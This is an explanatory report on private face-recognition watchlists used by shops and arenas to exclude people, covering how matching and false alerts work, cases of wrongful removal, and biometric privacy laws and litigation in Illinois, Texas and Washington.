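# Private face-recognition exclusion lists and the laws that limit them

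## How a private face watchlist works

A private face watchlist is a stored set of faces that triggers an alert when one of them appears on a business's cameras. A watchlist is an exclusion list if the business intends to refuse entry to the people on it or remove them. Shops keep exclusion lists of suspected thieves and people who have threatened staff. Arenas also use them, and one New York arena company has used face recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it. Illinois passed a biometric privacy law in 2008, and legislators, regulators and courts in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Australia and New Zealand have since tried various ways to limit how businesses use face recognition.

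*Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store after 'Orwellian' facial recognition software* (Donaldson, 2026) reported in February that staff had wrongly made Warren Rajah leave a Sainsbury's supermarket in Elephant and Castle, south London, that used one of these systems. According to the longer account in SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), three members of staff approached him, one looked from her phone to his face and back and nodded to her colleagues, and they took his shopping and told him to leave. Sainsbury's later said that the system had raised an alert about somebody else and staff had approached the wrong man. Rajah sent his passport and a headshot to Facewatch, the company that supplies the system, to establish that he was not on any list. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

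On that account, the software worked correctly. Sainsbury's and Facewatch both have an interest in this explanation, since it clears the product, but it is plausible because people carry out several of the steps that lead to a refusal.

### Who goes on the list, and on what evidence

Adding a face to a watchlist is called enrolment. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) contains one of the fuller public descriptions of the process. The supermarket group franchises more than 300 stores in New Zealand, some of which use face recognition. The report describes what staff are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do when a store is busy.

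After an incident, authorised staff can add a person to the watchlist using an image from the store's own CCTV. They must reasonably believe, on supporting evidence, that the person assaulted, threatened or abused someone, damaged property, or stole or tried to steal high-value goods. They can also add an accomplice, such as a getaway driver, or someone who returns in breach of a trespass notice (a formal order to stay away) issued for behaviour of that kind. Two staff members must confirm that the person meets the criteria and that the image is good enough to use. Staff may not add anyone under 18 or anyone with a disability. The entry includes the person's name if staff know it, a description of the behaviour, any trespass notice number and the names of the staff who verified the entry.

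No police officer or court takes part in adding someone to the list. Foodstuffs North Island argues that requiring a police file would leave a lot of theft off the list, because police have told its stores that they do not attend thefts worth less than NZ$1,000. But without police or court review, an entry can be no more reliable than the judgement of the people who made it.

Facewatch works to a similar standard, reasonable suspicion. According to SmarterArticles, a shop can add someone without a police report, and the person does not find out until a member of staff approaches them. In April 2025 a B&M store in Cardiff told Byron Long, aged 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. CCTV showed that he had paid for his only purchase on that visit, a £7 packet of cat treats. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial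 recognition* attributes the accusation to human error, not a false match by the software.

The evidence a business requires before adding someone to its list depends on the list's purpose. The Australian hardware chain Bunnings held images of hundreds of people it suspected of violence, theft or fraud, among other things, according to iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed*. Madison Square Garden, the New York arena company, listed lawyers simply because they worked at certain firms. Its software could identify hundreds of them from the profile pictures on their firms' websites, according to Cort Malone's *Exclusionary Tech at Sports and Entertainment Venues*. Some lists also reach beyond the business that made the entry. KQED (2026) quotes a visitor to a San Francisco grocery store as saying that the store's supplier builds one database across all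 the retailers it serves.

### From the camera to the alert

The following steps apply to everyone who walks in, whether or not they are on the list. A camera captures the face. Software finds it in the frame, aligns it and feeds it to a neural network, which turns it into a face template, a list of numbers that the software can compare with other templates. Current networks learn from very many photographs to produce numbers that are close together for two pictures of one person and far apart for two different people. No single number represents a feature such as the lips, although newspapers tend to describe the template as a set of facial measurements. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026), on a building in downtown Spokane that scans every visitor, lists the distance between the eyes, the width of the lips and the tilt of the brow.

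The software then runs a one-to-many search, comparing the visitor's template with every template on the watchlist and giving each pair a similarity score. If no score reaches the match threshold, staff see nothing. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards institute that runs large public tests of these algorithms, contrasts this with investigative searches, which set the threshold at zero and return a ranked set of candidates for a person to review. A shop can't search that way at its door because nearly everyone who enters is not on the watchlist, and the system must not alert staff to them.

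The owner sets the threshold, which Grother describes as a way to "implement a policy". A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts, in which a visitor is mistaken for someone on the list, but it also lets more listed people enter unnoticed. Foodstuffs North Island now uses 93%, above the 92.5% that New Zealand's privacy regulator recommended. The company calls this figure an accuracy level, but it is a cut-off on the similarity score, not the share of alerts that are correct. In the company's 2024 trial, staff confirmed 1,208 of 1,742 alerts, or 69%, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*.

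Faces are also harder to recognise in shop camera images than in passport photographs. Algorithms work best within what Grother calls a capture envelope, a range of acceptable pose, lighting, blur and resolution, and shoppers do not pose for the camera. A bad image can cause a false match as well as a miss. Grother shows an example in which a face image of 32 by 24 pixels scored high against a different person, and shows that both kinds of error rise as the head turns away from the camera. A poor picture at enrolment is a continuing problem because the software compares every later visitor with it.

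When a score clears the threshold, the system alerts staff. In one Foodstuffs trial, the alert included the person's name, the time, the store, the camera image and a label reading "High Risk" or "Extreme Threat", according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. Some systems also control the door. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported on a convenience store whose supplier, Blue Line Technology, advertised that its product would block entry to people whose pictures a store had loaded.

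### The staff check, the refusal and the record

At Foodstuffs North Island, two trained staff members must compare the images and agree that the faces are "reasonably identical" before anyone acts. Staff then respond, sometimes with contracted guards, and their response may depend on the behaviour described in the entry. Sainsbury's says a trained manager reviews every potential match. However, Retail Customer Experience (2026) reported that Sainsbury's suspended the system at one store in August 2026 after employees mishandled what the company called a valid alert and confronted a customer who had scanned his purchases and his loyalty card.

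A manager who compares two pictures on a screen can catch a bad match, but someone still has to find the right person in the shop. Sainsbury's says the mistake in Rajah's case happened at that step. The comparison would not have helped Byron Long either, because the picture really was of him.

These systems delete most of the data quickly. Foodstuffs North Island deletes the image and template of an unmatched visitor within 60 seconds. Bunnings' system did so in about four milliseconds, according to *Facial recognition technology on trial*, a note by the law firm Gadens on the litigation over that system. When there is a match, the Foodstuffs system keeps the new image and template until midnight. It keeps a written record of the alert, without the image or template, for three years. The watchlist entry lasts three months for an accomplice and up to two years for an offender.

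Someone who wants to come off the list early can email the company. The request should give the store, the date and time of the incident, what happened, and why the company should remove the entry. Someone wrongly accused may not know which incident staff have in mind, and would first have to ask for a copy of the entry, which the company's rules allow once it has verified their identity. The company also reviews enrolments every quarter and deletes those that show inaccuracy, bias or a faulty process.

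### How often the system flags a stranger

Suppose the software compares two different people and wrongly declares a match with probability f. This is the false match rate per comparison. The chance that one such comparison correctly stays below the threshold is 1 − f. A visitor who is not on the list passes without an alert only if all N comparisons with the list stay below it, and if the comparisons are independent the chance of that is (1 − f)^N. So the chance that an unlisted visitor triggers a false alert is

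1 − (1 − f)^N

When f is much smaller than 1/N, this is very close to N × f. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives both forms.

A face-recognition system with a very low false match rate can still produce mostly false alerts. If the rate is one in a million and the list has 1,000 people, each unlisted visitor has about a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alert. If 5,000 people visit a shop in a day, two of them are listed, and the system detects 90% of listed visitors, then the 4,998 unlisted visitors will set off about 5 false alerts and the two listed visitors will set off 1.8 true ones on average. Roughly three in four alerts are false because the system makes five million comparisons a day and almost none of them involve anyone the shop is looking for.

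| People on the list | Listed people who visit that day | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 49.7 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 49.6 | 18 | 27% |

A list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. If the people added are local and visit as often as those already listed, true alerts also rise about tenfold and the share of correct alerts hardly changes, as in the last row. If they come from distant shops and seldom visit, the result is closer to the second row, and about 96 in 100 alerts would be false. The owner could bring false alerts back to about 5 a day by raising the threshold until f fell to one in ten million, but the system would then miss more of the listed visitors.

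The New Zealand trial looks much better than this example. It ran in 25 supermarkets for seven months, and staff did not confirm 534 alerts. If every store ran the system throughout, that is about one unconfirmed alert per store every ten days. Foodstuffs stores search only their own lists, which keeps N small, and the real f may have been lower than one in a million. Unconfirmed alerts are also only a rough measure of false ones, since staff can accept a wrong match or reject a correct one. Still, staff did not confirm about three in ten alerts during the trial, which the regulator found lawful.

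The formula does not work for every algorithm. NIST notes that a significant minority do not search by making N separate comparisons, and some of these adjust their scores so that a longer list does not bring more false alerts. For those, only a trial with a full list can measure the false-alert rate. Cameras may also scan a visitor several times during one trip, as they did in the New Zealand trial, and each scan is another chance of a false alert.

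The formula also gives an average, so it doesn't show which customers get the false alerts. Someone who closely resembles a listed person may set off the system repeatedly, while most customers never do. An unlisted customer who shops weekly at the store in the example would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alert in a year only if the risk at each visit were the same and independent. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) makes the related point that a larger gallery is more likely to contain a strong lookalike. This matters for the staff check because the wrong faces that reach staff are the ones most like a listed face, which makes them the hardest to reject by eye.

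An unlisted visitor's risk of a false match also depends on the demographic make-up of the list. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) notes that the simple formula assumes one false match rate for everybody, while in practice false matches are more common between people of the same demographic group. Suppose they occur only within groups, at a rate of one in a million for each group, and that 800 of the 1,000 people on the list belong to group A and 200 to group B. An unlisted visitor from group A then faces four times the risk of one from group B, even though the software is equally accurate for both. In addition to this effect, real algorithms have error rates that differ between groups, called demographic differentials.

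### Two different harms

A watchlist can bar the wrong person because of an error, or bar the person its owner intended to exclude, but for a bad reason.

The error can arise at three points. The software may match a stranger to a listed face, staff may approach the wrong customer after a correct alert, or an entry may accuse someone of a theft that never happened. Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026) describes shoppers affected by the last two errors. The effect on the shopper is much the same in each case. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* quotes a man whom staff wrongly accused and ordered out of a Home Bargains store, who said afterwards that he "was scared to go into a shop". The formula covers only the first kind of error, and better matching software would reduce only that kind. Sainsbury's quotes an accuracy of 99.98% for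 its system. SmarterArticles objects that this is the supplier's own figure for matches that the supplier adjudicates, and that it does not measure whether the allegation behind an entry is true.

The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, focused on false matches in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Better algorithms and cameras and a higher match threshold are sensible answers to such a complaint.

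Accuracy improvements do nothing for a lawyer whom an arena has correctly recognised. Malone calls Madison Square Garden's use of the technology "punitive as opposed to protective", and a perfect algorithm would only have made the punishment more reliable. Errors can even help to limit a list. Every false alert takes up staff time and may insult a paying customer, so an owner with poor software has a reason to list only people who really worry the staff. Better software allows either fewer false alerts or a longer list, and nothing in the technology pushes the owner towards fewer alerts. If the false match rate in the example above fell a hundredfold, to one in a hundred million, the shop could keep its 1,000 names and go from five false alerts a day to one every twenty days, or it could lengthen the list to 100,000 names and still have five a day.

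Face-recognition software is already accurate enough to search long lists. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people and ran ten algorithms against it in 2026. They ranked his portrait first, with a high score, when given later photographs that showed him at steep angles, including one in full profile. Those searches used still photographs rather than footage of a crowd coming through a turnstile, but an exclusion list of a few thousand people is also far smaller than that database.

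### The owner's right to refuse entry

In common-law countries, a shop that is open to the public gives people implied permission to enter, but by default the owner can withdraw that permission from a particular person for almost any reason, or for none. Someone who stays after that is a trespasser. Malone writes that Madison Square Garden, as a private facility, may set its terms of entry as it sees fit, so long as they comply with the law.

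The main limits come from anti-discrimination statutes, which bind businesses open to the public ("public accommodations" in American law). Title II of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hotels, restaurants and entertainment venues to discriminate by race, colour, religion or national origin. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers more businesses and more grounds, including sex and disability. Neither law stops a business from excluding someone simply because they work at a law firm that is suing the owner, or because they were once rude to a cashier. A few places go further. New Jersey's supreme court held in *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel* (1982), a card counter's case against a casino, that owners who open their premises to the public may not exclude people unreasonably. In New York, a civil-rights provision protects ticket holders at theatres and concert halls, but not at sporting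 events.

For most of its history, the owner's right to exclude people was hard to use against anyone the staff did not know by sight. Foodstuffs North Island says its stores relied on guards to remember previous offenders, and that a banned person could get back in if he changed his appearance, or if the guard who knew him was off shift or had left the job.

With face recognition, a guard on his first day can enforce a ban against someone he has never seen, and the software can check for thousands of such people as easily as for ten. Foodstuffs North Island cites an independent evaluator's estimate that its system has cut breaches of trespass notices by 31%. That is a real gain for a supermarket worker whom a customer has assaulted. The owner does not need to have met the people on the list either, since, as Grother notes, photographs of faces are easy to get from social media, conferences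 and corporate websites. An arena owner in 1990 had much the same legal power to turn away every lawyer at a hostile firm, but would have needed a doorman who could recognize them all.

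## Consent laws in Illinois, Texas and Washington, 2008–2026

The biometric privacy laws of Illinois, Texas and Washington regulate the scanning of faces but do not limit the owner's right to refuse entry. Illinois has the strictest of the three. In 2008 a California company was offering Illinois shoppers a way to pay for groceries with a fingerprint, according to *One State Stands Out in Restricting Corporate Use of Biometrics* (2021), a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal. Knopp and Derrick's *Minimizing Legal Risks for Retailers that Use Biometric Data* identifies it as Pay By Touch. The company then went bankrupt and planned to sell its fingerprint database. In response, the Illinois chapter of the ACLU, a civil liberties group, sponsored the bill that became the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually called BIPA.

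The findings at the start of the Act are mostly about that kind of danger. The legislature noted that a person can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. It mentioned security screening as a growing use of biometrics, but not that a business might use a scan to keep someone out.

### What BIPA requires

The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry, so it covers face templates. Because it does not cover photographs, a shop may still pin up pictures of suspected thieves behind the till.

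A business that holds templates must publish a policy on how long it keeps them and how it destroys them. It must destroy each template when the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last interaction with the business, whichever comes first. A two-year ban fits within that limit, but a lifetime ban is harder to enforce by face recognition because the business would have to delete the template after three years if the person stayed away.

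Before it collects a template, the business must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long. It must also get a written release, which means informed written consent. Since August 2024 the Act has expressly accepted an electronic signature.

The business may pass a template to someone else only with the person's consent, to complete a financial transaction the person asked for, or where a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. The Act has no exception for warning other shops or for volunteering a template to the police. It also forbids a business to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" a template, even with the person's consent. A supplier that charged shops for a shared watchlist, on which one shop's entry can trigger alerts at others, would have trouble complying with either rule. A business must also protect templates at least as well as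 its other confidential data.

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation has a private right of action, meaning they can sue without waiting for a regulator. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater. The court can also award legal fees and order the business to stop the violation.

The Act exempts government bodies, their contractors and many financial institutions, but it has no general exemption for security. Mondaq's *Biometrics in Retail Part 1* lists loss prevention, retailers' term for stopping theft, among the uses the Act covers.

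### Why a watchlist can hardly comply

In Illinois, a shop that runs a one-to-many search needs a written release from every visitor, because the search makes a template of each one. A sign at the door is not enough. Claims Journal describes a MotoMart convenience store in Missouri that kept its door locked until customers looked up at a camera and Blue Line Technology's system had checked them against people convicted of crimes at MotoMart stores. The store had a warning sign and a flashing light, but a few miles away in Illinois the same system would have been unlawful without written consent.

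Enrolling people on a watchlist is even harder. A shop usually makes the template from CCTV footage of the incident, and under BIPA it would first need the suspected thief's signed consent, which someone who expects to be barred has no reason to give. An arena that wanted to list lawyers using photos from their firms' websites would have to write to each lawyer and ask for consent.

A business could get around this by collecting signatures from everybody in advance. A membership warehouse could require a signed release when people join, then use a member's face template later if that member stole something. The Act does not expressly forbid this. An arena that sells tickets through an app could try the same, though it would miss anyone who came on a friend's ticket. But such a list would no longer be covert, and an ordinary shop that people walk into from the street has no opportunity to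 ask for signatures.

Businesses have also argued that a template made from a photograph should be exempt, as photographs are. Clearview AI, which built a face-search database from pictures it copied from the internet, made that argument in federal court in Illinois. Cahoy reports in *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI* that the judge rejected it because the Act exempts photographs but not the face geometry that software extracts from them.

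A shop has a better argument about visitors who match nobody on its list. In June 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states held in *Zellmer v. Meta* that BIPA does not cover a face scan that cannot identify a person, according to a client alert by the law firm Benesch. A shop could argue that it does not know who its unlisted visitors are and deletes their templates almost at once. If an Illinois court agreed, only people on the list could sue over the scans. But the shop makes each template to check whether the visitor is on its list, and Illinois courts do not have to follow the ruling.

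### A claim for every scan

Few people used BIPA in its early years. Reuters found nearly 750 suits filed between 2015 and 2021, most of them after the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* in January 2019. In that case, an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. The court held that he could sue over the violation itself, without showing further injury. This matters a great deal for face watchlists because most people a shop scans never notice anything.

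Plaintiffs filed more than 1,000 biometrics class actions between 2019 and March 2022, according to Orrick's *No end in sight biometrics litigation trends* (2022). Many of the defendants were employers that used fingerprint time clocks. Facebook settled a class action for $650 million, and TikTok's parent company settled another for $92 million.

Latrina Cothron, an employee of the hamburger chain White Castle, sued the company over fingerprint scans she made to use its computer system. White Castle argued that she had sued too late because her claim arose with her first scan. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan, so she could still sue over the later ones. White Castle warned that this could make it liable for more than $17 billion. The court acknowledged the problem and suggested that the legislature clarify its intention.

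An amendment to Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act that took effect in August 2024 limits a person to "at most, one recovery" from a business that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from them by the same method.

A store that negligently or recklessly scans 10,000 people 20 times each makes 200,000 scans. A weekly shopper reaches 20 scans in about five months, or sooner if the cameras scan her more than once per visit.

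| Maximum damages for collection | Negligent ($1,000) | Intentional or reckless ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the amendment, one award per scan | $200 million | $1 billion |
| After the amendment, one award per person | $10 million | $50 million |

The amendment divides the maximum by the number of scans per person, which is 20 for this store. For Reginald Clay, a truck driver who alleges that the Union Pacific railroad scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times, the maximum falls from $7.5 million to $5,000. The amendment helps employers much more than shops, because employers scan a limited number of people very often, while shops scan a great many people a few times each. Each new person a shop scans still adds $1,000 or $5,000 to what the owner might owe.

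These figures are maximums. The *Cothron* court thought that judges may award less, and that nothing in the Act authorised damages that would destroy a business. However, the table covers only collection. The amendment separately limits awards for disclosure to one per person for each recipient, so a store that also passed the templates to one outside company could face up to twice the amount shown.

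### Whether the amendment covers older scans

The legislature did not say whether the new limit applied to pending suits. At least three federal district courts and several state courts decided that the limit did not apply to them, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. Illinois courts apply an amendment to pending cases if it changes procedure or remedies, but not if it changes substantive rights. One district judge thought that whether someone had been "injured just once or injured more than a thousand times" was plainly a matter of substance.

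The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, disagreed on 1 April 2026 in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. Chief Judge Brennan pointed out that the legislature had changed only the section on damages, not the duties. He also reasoned that plaintiffs had never had a right to a fixed sum for each scan, because awards were probably always discretionary. The plaintiffs objected that the limit removed a company's financial reason to stop breaking the law. Brennan replied that every change in damages affects how companies behave, and that Illinois courts still treat such changes as procedural.

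The objection has some force for employers, because once an employer has unlawfully scanned its whole staff, further scans by the same method don't increase the damages it can owe. It is weaker for shops, which keep scanning new people. The amendment also left the timing rule from *Cothron* in place, so a customer can still sue a shop over last month's scan even if the shop first scanned them ten years ago.

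Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026), in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*, call this a critical question for Illinois employers. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect the ruling to lower settlements. Illinois courts may still rule differently, because state judges do not have to follow a federal court on Illinois law. The state's appellate courts had not decided the point when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* appeared.

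The ruling could send more cases to state courts. Federal courts generally hear an individual's state-law claim against an out-of-state company only if it is worth more than $75,000, and a class action only if it is worth more than $5 million. An individual claim for $5,000 would usually have to go to a state court, which could decline to apply the limit that made the claim so small. Since people have five years to sue under BIPA, they can keep filing claims over scans from before the amendment until August 2029.

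The litigation has continued despite the limit on damages. In October 2026, Bilyk reported in *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit* that potentially thousands of truck drivers could go ahead with a class action against Union Pacific.

### The suits against retailers

Hunton Privacy Blog's *Facing Privacy Suits About Facial Recognition* (2017) warned that retailers using biometrics for security or loss prevention could be sued. Some since have been, but those suits have achieved much less than the ones over fingerprint time clocks. An employee knows she has put her finger on a scanner, while a shopper who looks up at a ceiling camera can't tell whether anyone is running face-recognition software on the footage.

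In 2019 customers sued Home Depot in federal court in Atlanta and Lowe's in a state court in Chicago. Biometric Update's *BIPA suit brought against Home Depot for loss prevention biometrics* says the Home Depot complaint alleged that cameras in all 76 of the chain's Illinois stores tracked each shopper by face from the entrance to the checkout. Wood Floor Business' *Lawsuits Accuse Home Depot, Lowe's of Using Facial Recognition Technology on Customers* reports that the plaintiffs in both cases accused the chains of tracking shoppers by face without notice or consent. The press apparently did not report how the suits ended.

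Clearview's customers were sued next. Shoppers alleged that the department store Macy's had run pictures from its security cameras through Clearview's database, and in January 2022 a federal judge in Chicago allowed BIPA claims against Macy's to proceed. *Walmart, Best Buy, Kohl's, Home Depot Scanned Illinois Shoppers' Faces Without Consent* describes further class actions that made similar allegations against four more chains in August 2022. Searching Clearview's database differs from watching for listed people at the door, because staff look for one unknown person among a vast number of faces after the event, but it still involves making a template of the shopper's face.

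The plaintiffs had first tried to add these retailers to the main Clearview litigation. The judge refused because the deadline for gathering evidence was too close, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit filed against retail giants in Illinois alleges biometric data privacy violations*. The man suing Walmart dropped his case that October without giving a reason. Walmart told Bloomberg Law that it had paid no settlement (*Walmart Customer Drops Biometric Privacy Lawsuit Over Face Scans*, 2022).

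A suit over the security cameras of the Chicago Blackhawks, an ice hockey team, ended similarly when the plaintiff agreed to dismiss it voluntarily, according to IAPP's *BIPA lawsuit against hockey team dismissed, duplicative claims against tech co. dismissed*.

A federal court allowed claims against Target to proceed. Four Illinois residents filed *Arnold et al v. Target Corporation* in May 2024, alleging that the chain used face recognition against shoplifters without written notice or consent. According to JURIST's *Federal court allows illegal data collection claims against Target to move forward* (2024), they also accused it of not disclosing how long it kept the data or whether it shared them. MediaPost's *Target Must Face Privacy Claims Over Alleged Facial Recognition* reports that Target denies using face recognition and asked the judge to penalise the plaintiffs for bringing what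 it called a "bogus" suit.

In November 2024 Judge Jeremy Daniel let the case continue. He found that the plaintiffs' news reports and similar sources supported a "plausible inference" that Target was doing what they alleged, according to Law360's *Arnold et al v. Target Corporation* (2024). This standard is easy to meet, because at this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would amount to a violation if they were true. The ruling still helps later plaintiffs, who will seldom have better evidence than news reports before a court orders the retailer to hand over documents.

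The most recent case, over cameras at Home Depot's self-checkout kiosks, ended within months. National Law Review's *Home Depot Facial Scan Lawsuit Voluntarily Dismissed* (2025) reports that the plaintiff dropped it in October 2025, also without explanation, and can sue again.

So many withdrawals could mean that the retailers were not scanning faces in Illinois, or that they were and the plaintiffs could not prove it. These suits have not yet produced a known judgment on whether a shop's exclusion list breaks BIPA.

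### The Clearview settlements

The suit that most directly restricted private businesses was against Clearview, not a retailer. The ACLU filed it in an Illinois state court in 2020 and settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to permanently stop giving most private businesses and individuals in the United States access to its face database. It also agreed to deny access to everyone in Illinois, including the state and local police, for five years. Some of the settlement's exceptions follow those in BIPA, such as the one for financial institutions.

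The settlement gave one state's law an unusually large effect, because a shop in Ohio could no longer buy a product that Ohio law allowed. But it covers only Clearview's database. Clearview can still sell its matching software without it, and a shop that watches for 200 people it has already photographed doesn't need billions of pictures from the internet.

In March 2025, a judge approved a settlement in a separate federal class action against Clearview. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the people in its database received a claim to a share of the company's value. That share was then estimated to be worth about $52 million. The settlement added no new limits on sales to businesses, and it gave class members a financial interest in Clearview's success.

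Neither settlement affects Clearview's competitors. PimEyes, which searches the web for pictures of a face, operates overseas, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that even the toughest state privacy law does little against a company that plaintiffs have trouble finding.

### Texas and Washington

Texas also requires a business to inform people and get their consent before it captures their face geometry for a commercial purpose, but the consent does not have to be written. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation. The store in the example, which scanned 10,000 people, could in theory owe $250 million even if a court counted each person only once, five times the Illinois maximum after the amendment. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so the store would owe nothing unless that office brought a case.

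The Texas attorney general sued Facebook in February 2022 for recognising faces in users' photographs, and in July 2024 its parent company, Meta, agreed to pay $1.4 billion. An amendment that took effect in January 2026 exempts AI systems that a business uses to prevent or respond to fraud, harassment or other illegal activity. This seems to include watchlists of shoplifters, so a similar case against a shop is unlikely.

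Washington's law, passed in 2017, also leaves enforcement to the attorney general. It regulates only the enrolment of biometric data for a "commercial purpose", which it defines mainly in terms of marketing. It excludes security purposes, including the prevention of shoplifting. A 2023 Washington law on health data counts biometric data as health data and allows private suits, but it also has an exception for preventing illegal activity.

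As a result, a building in Spokane openly scans everyone who walks in. A July 2026 headline in The Spokesman-Review called the technology "virtually unregulated in Washington". In other states too, according to Mondaq, rules on marketing and profiling tend to be stricter than those on security.

### Evidence that businesses switch it off

The clearest example is Madison Square Garden's owner, which also runs the Chicago Theatre. The company uses face recognition at its New York venues to enforce a ban on opposing lawyers. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who has written a book on face recognition, has said in interviews that it does not do this at the Chicago Theatre because of the Illinois law. The same owner has the same ban in both cities, so this is close to a controlled comparison, although it rests on one reporter's account of one company.

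Mondaq's *Madison Square Garden Uses Facial Recognition to Keep Out Certain People* says that Illinois would not permit this use of face recognition. A lawyer quoted in Biometric Update's *Company's enemies list enforced with facial recognition prompts legal challenge, debate* thought that only Portland's outright ban would have stopped it, and that in New York City a posted notice was apparently enough. The two views are compatible if the lawyer meant that consent laws allow face recognition when people agree to it, though lawyers who are suing an arena are unlikely to agree.

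Makers of consumer products switch features off state by state. Google has disabled familiar-face recognition on its home cameras in Illinois, and Sony does not sell its robot dog there. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, complained that BIPA was making Illinois "a technology desert" and reposted the remark in *Thousands Of Stores Will Soon Use Facial Recognition*. NetChoice was lobbying against such laws, but its complaint suggests that BIPA had some effect.

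The evidence for shops is weaker. No large chain has publicly said that it runs a watchlist in other states and turns it off in Illinois, and the MotoMart comparison shows a difference in law, not a chain changing its behaviour at the state line. A chain would have little to gain from saying so, since it would be telling customers in other states that it was scanning them.

### The reason for the ban

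Critics often say these laws regulate the collection of faces and ignore why a business wants to exclude someone. This is true of BIPA. The Act doesn't list acceptable reasons for a ban, set a standard of evidence for an accusation, or give shoppers a way to challenge an entry. A shopper whom staff remove because of a false alert has the same claim to $1,000 or $5,000 as one whom the camera scanned without raising an alert. If every visitor had signed a release, BIPA would allow a business to keep an exclusion list of its owner's critics on the same terms as a list of thieves.

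The lawyer ban depended on face scans, because staff could not have recognised so many lawyers by sight. A rule that stops the scanning therefore removes most of the ban's practical effect, and no one has to prove the owner's motive, which is difficult to do in court. They only need to show that there was no signed release, which is easy.

A drawback of Illinois's consent rule is that it applies even when a shop owner has a good reason to use face recognition. Kush Hans, who owns a convenience store in Yakima, Washington, installed Blue Line's door system in 2017 after a masked robber killed a clerk who was his relative. Claims Journal describes a 2018 video in which two men in ski masks, apparently armed, pull at the locked door and run away. Hans said there had been no robberies since he installed the system. An Illinois shop could not use the same system without a written release from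 every customer.

The video is weaker evidence for face watchlists than it looks. The men were masked, so the software did not recognise them. The door stayed shut because it would not open for a covered face, and a clerk with a buzzer could also have kept it shut. The case mostly shows the benefit of a lock, although watchlists do have real benefits for shop staff, as the New Zealand figures on trespass suggest.

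Texas law comes closer to regulating exclusion lists by the reason people are put on them. A list of suspected thieves seems to fall within its new exemption for preventing illegal activity, but a list of opposing lawyers probably does not, since suing an arena is legal. The arena's owner would have needed the lawyers' consent if a court accepted that the ban served a commercial purpose. Washington's security exemption would not cover a list of opposing lawyers either, but the state's law probably wouldn't apply to one because it defines commercial purpose so narrowly.

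A limit on face scans also works only while faces are the easiest way to identify people. In *Facial Recognition Systems in the US*, Schneier (2024) argues that the real problem is identification followed by discrimination, and that phone signals, number plates or gait could identify people just as well. An arena in Chicago could check the names on its ticket orders against a list of lawyers at hostile firms, although this would catch only those who had bought their own tickets. BIPA would not apply, because a name is not biometric data.

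## What accuracy tests found, 2018–2026

Illinois's consent law treats false and correct alerts alike, but public debate about face recognition has focused more on its errors and whether they fall mostly on women and people who are not white. Researchers and government laboratories have tested this since 2018, mainly with portraits, mugshots and police systems. None of the large tests measured a shop's exclusion list, so applying their results to shops requires some care.

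### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which started much of the argument over accuracy, tested software that classifies faces as male or female, not face recognition. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, a group with a fairly even mix of sexes and skin tones. The products misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

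Worse photographs from some of the African parliaments could have explained the pattern, so *Gender Shades* repeats the comparison with only the South African pictures, which were consistent in pose and lighting. The pattern held, and all the errors Microsoft's product made on these pictures were on darker-skinned women.

A watchlist identifies people, whereas a sex classifier only sorts faces into two categories. Software could get a woman's sex wrong and still match her to her own photograph, so the 34.7% figure does not directly measure a shopper's risk of a false alert. The more lasting contribution was the method of breaking errors down by group, because the three products' overall accuracies of 88% to 94% sound acceptable but hide the differences between groups.

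### The 2019 NIST study

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, visa and immigration photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings. They complained that people had widely cited research on sex classifiers as evidence against face recognition.

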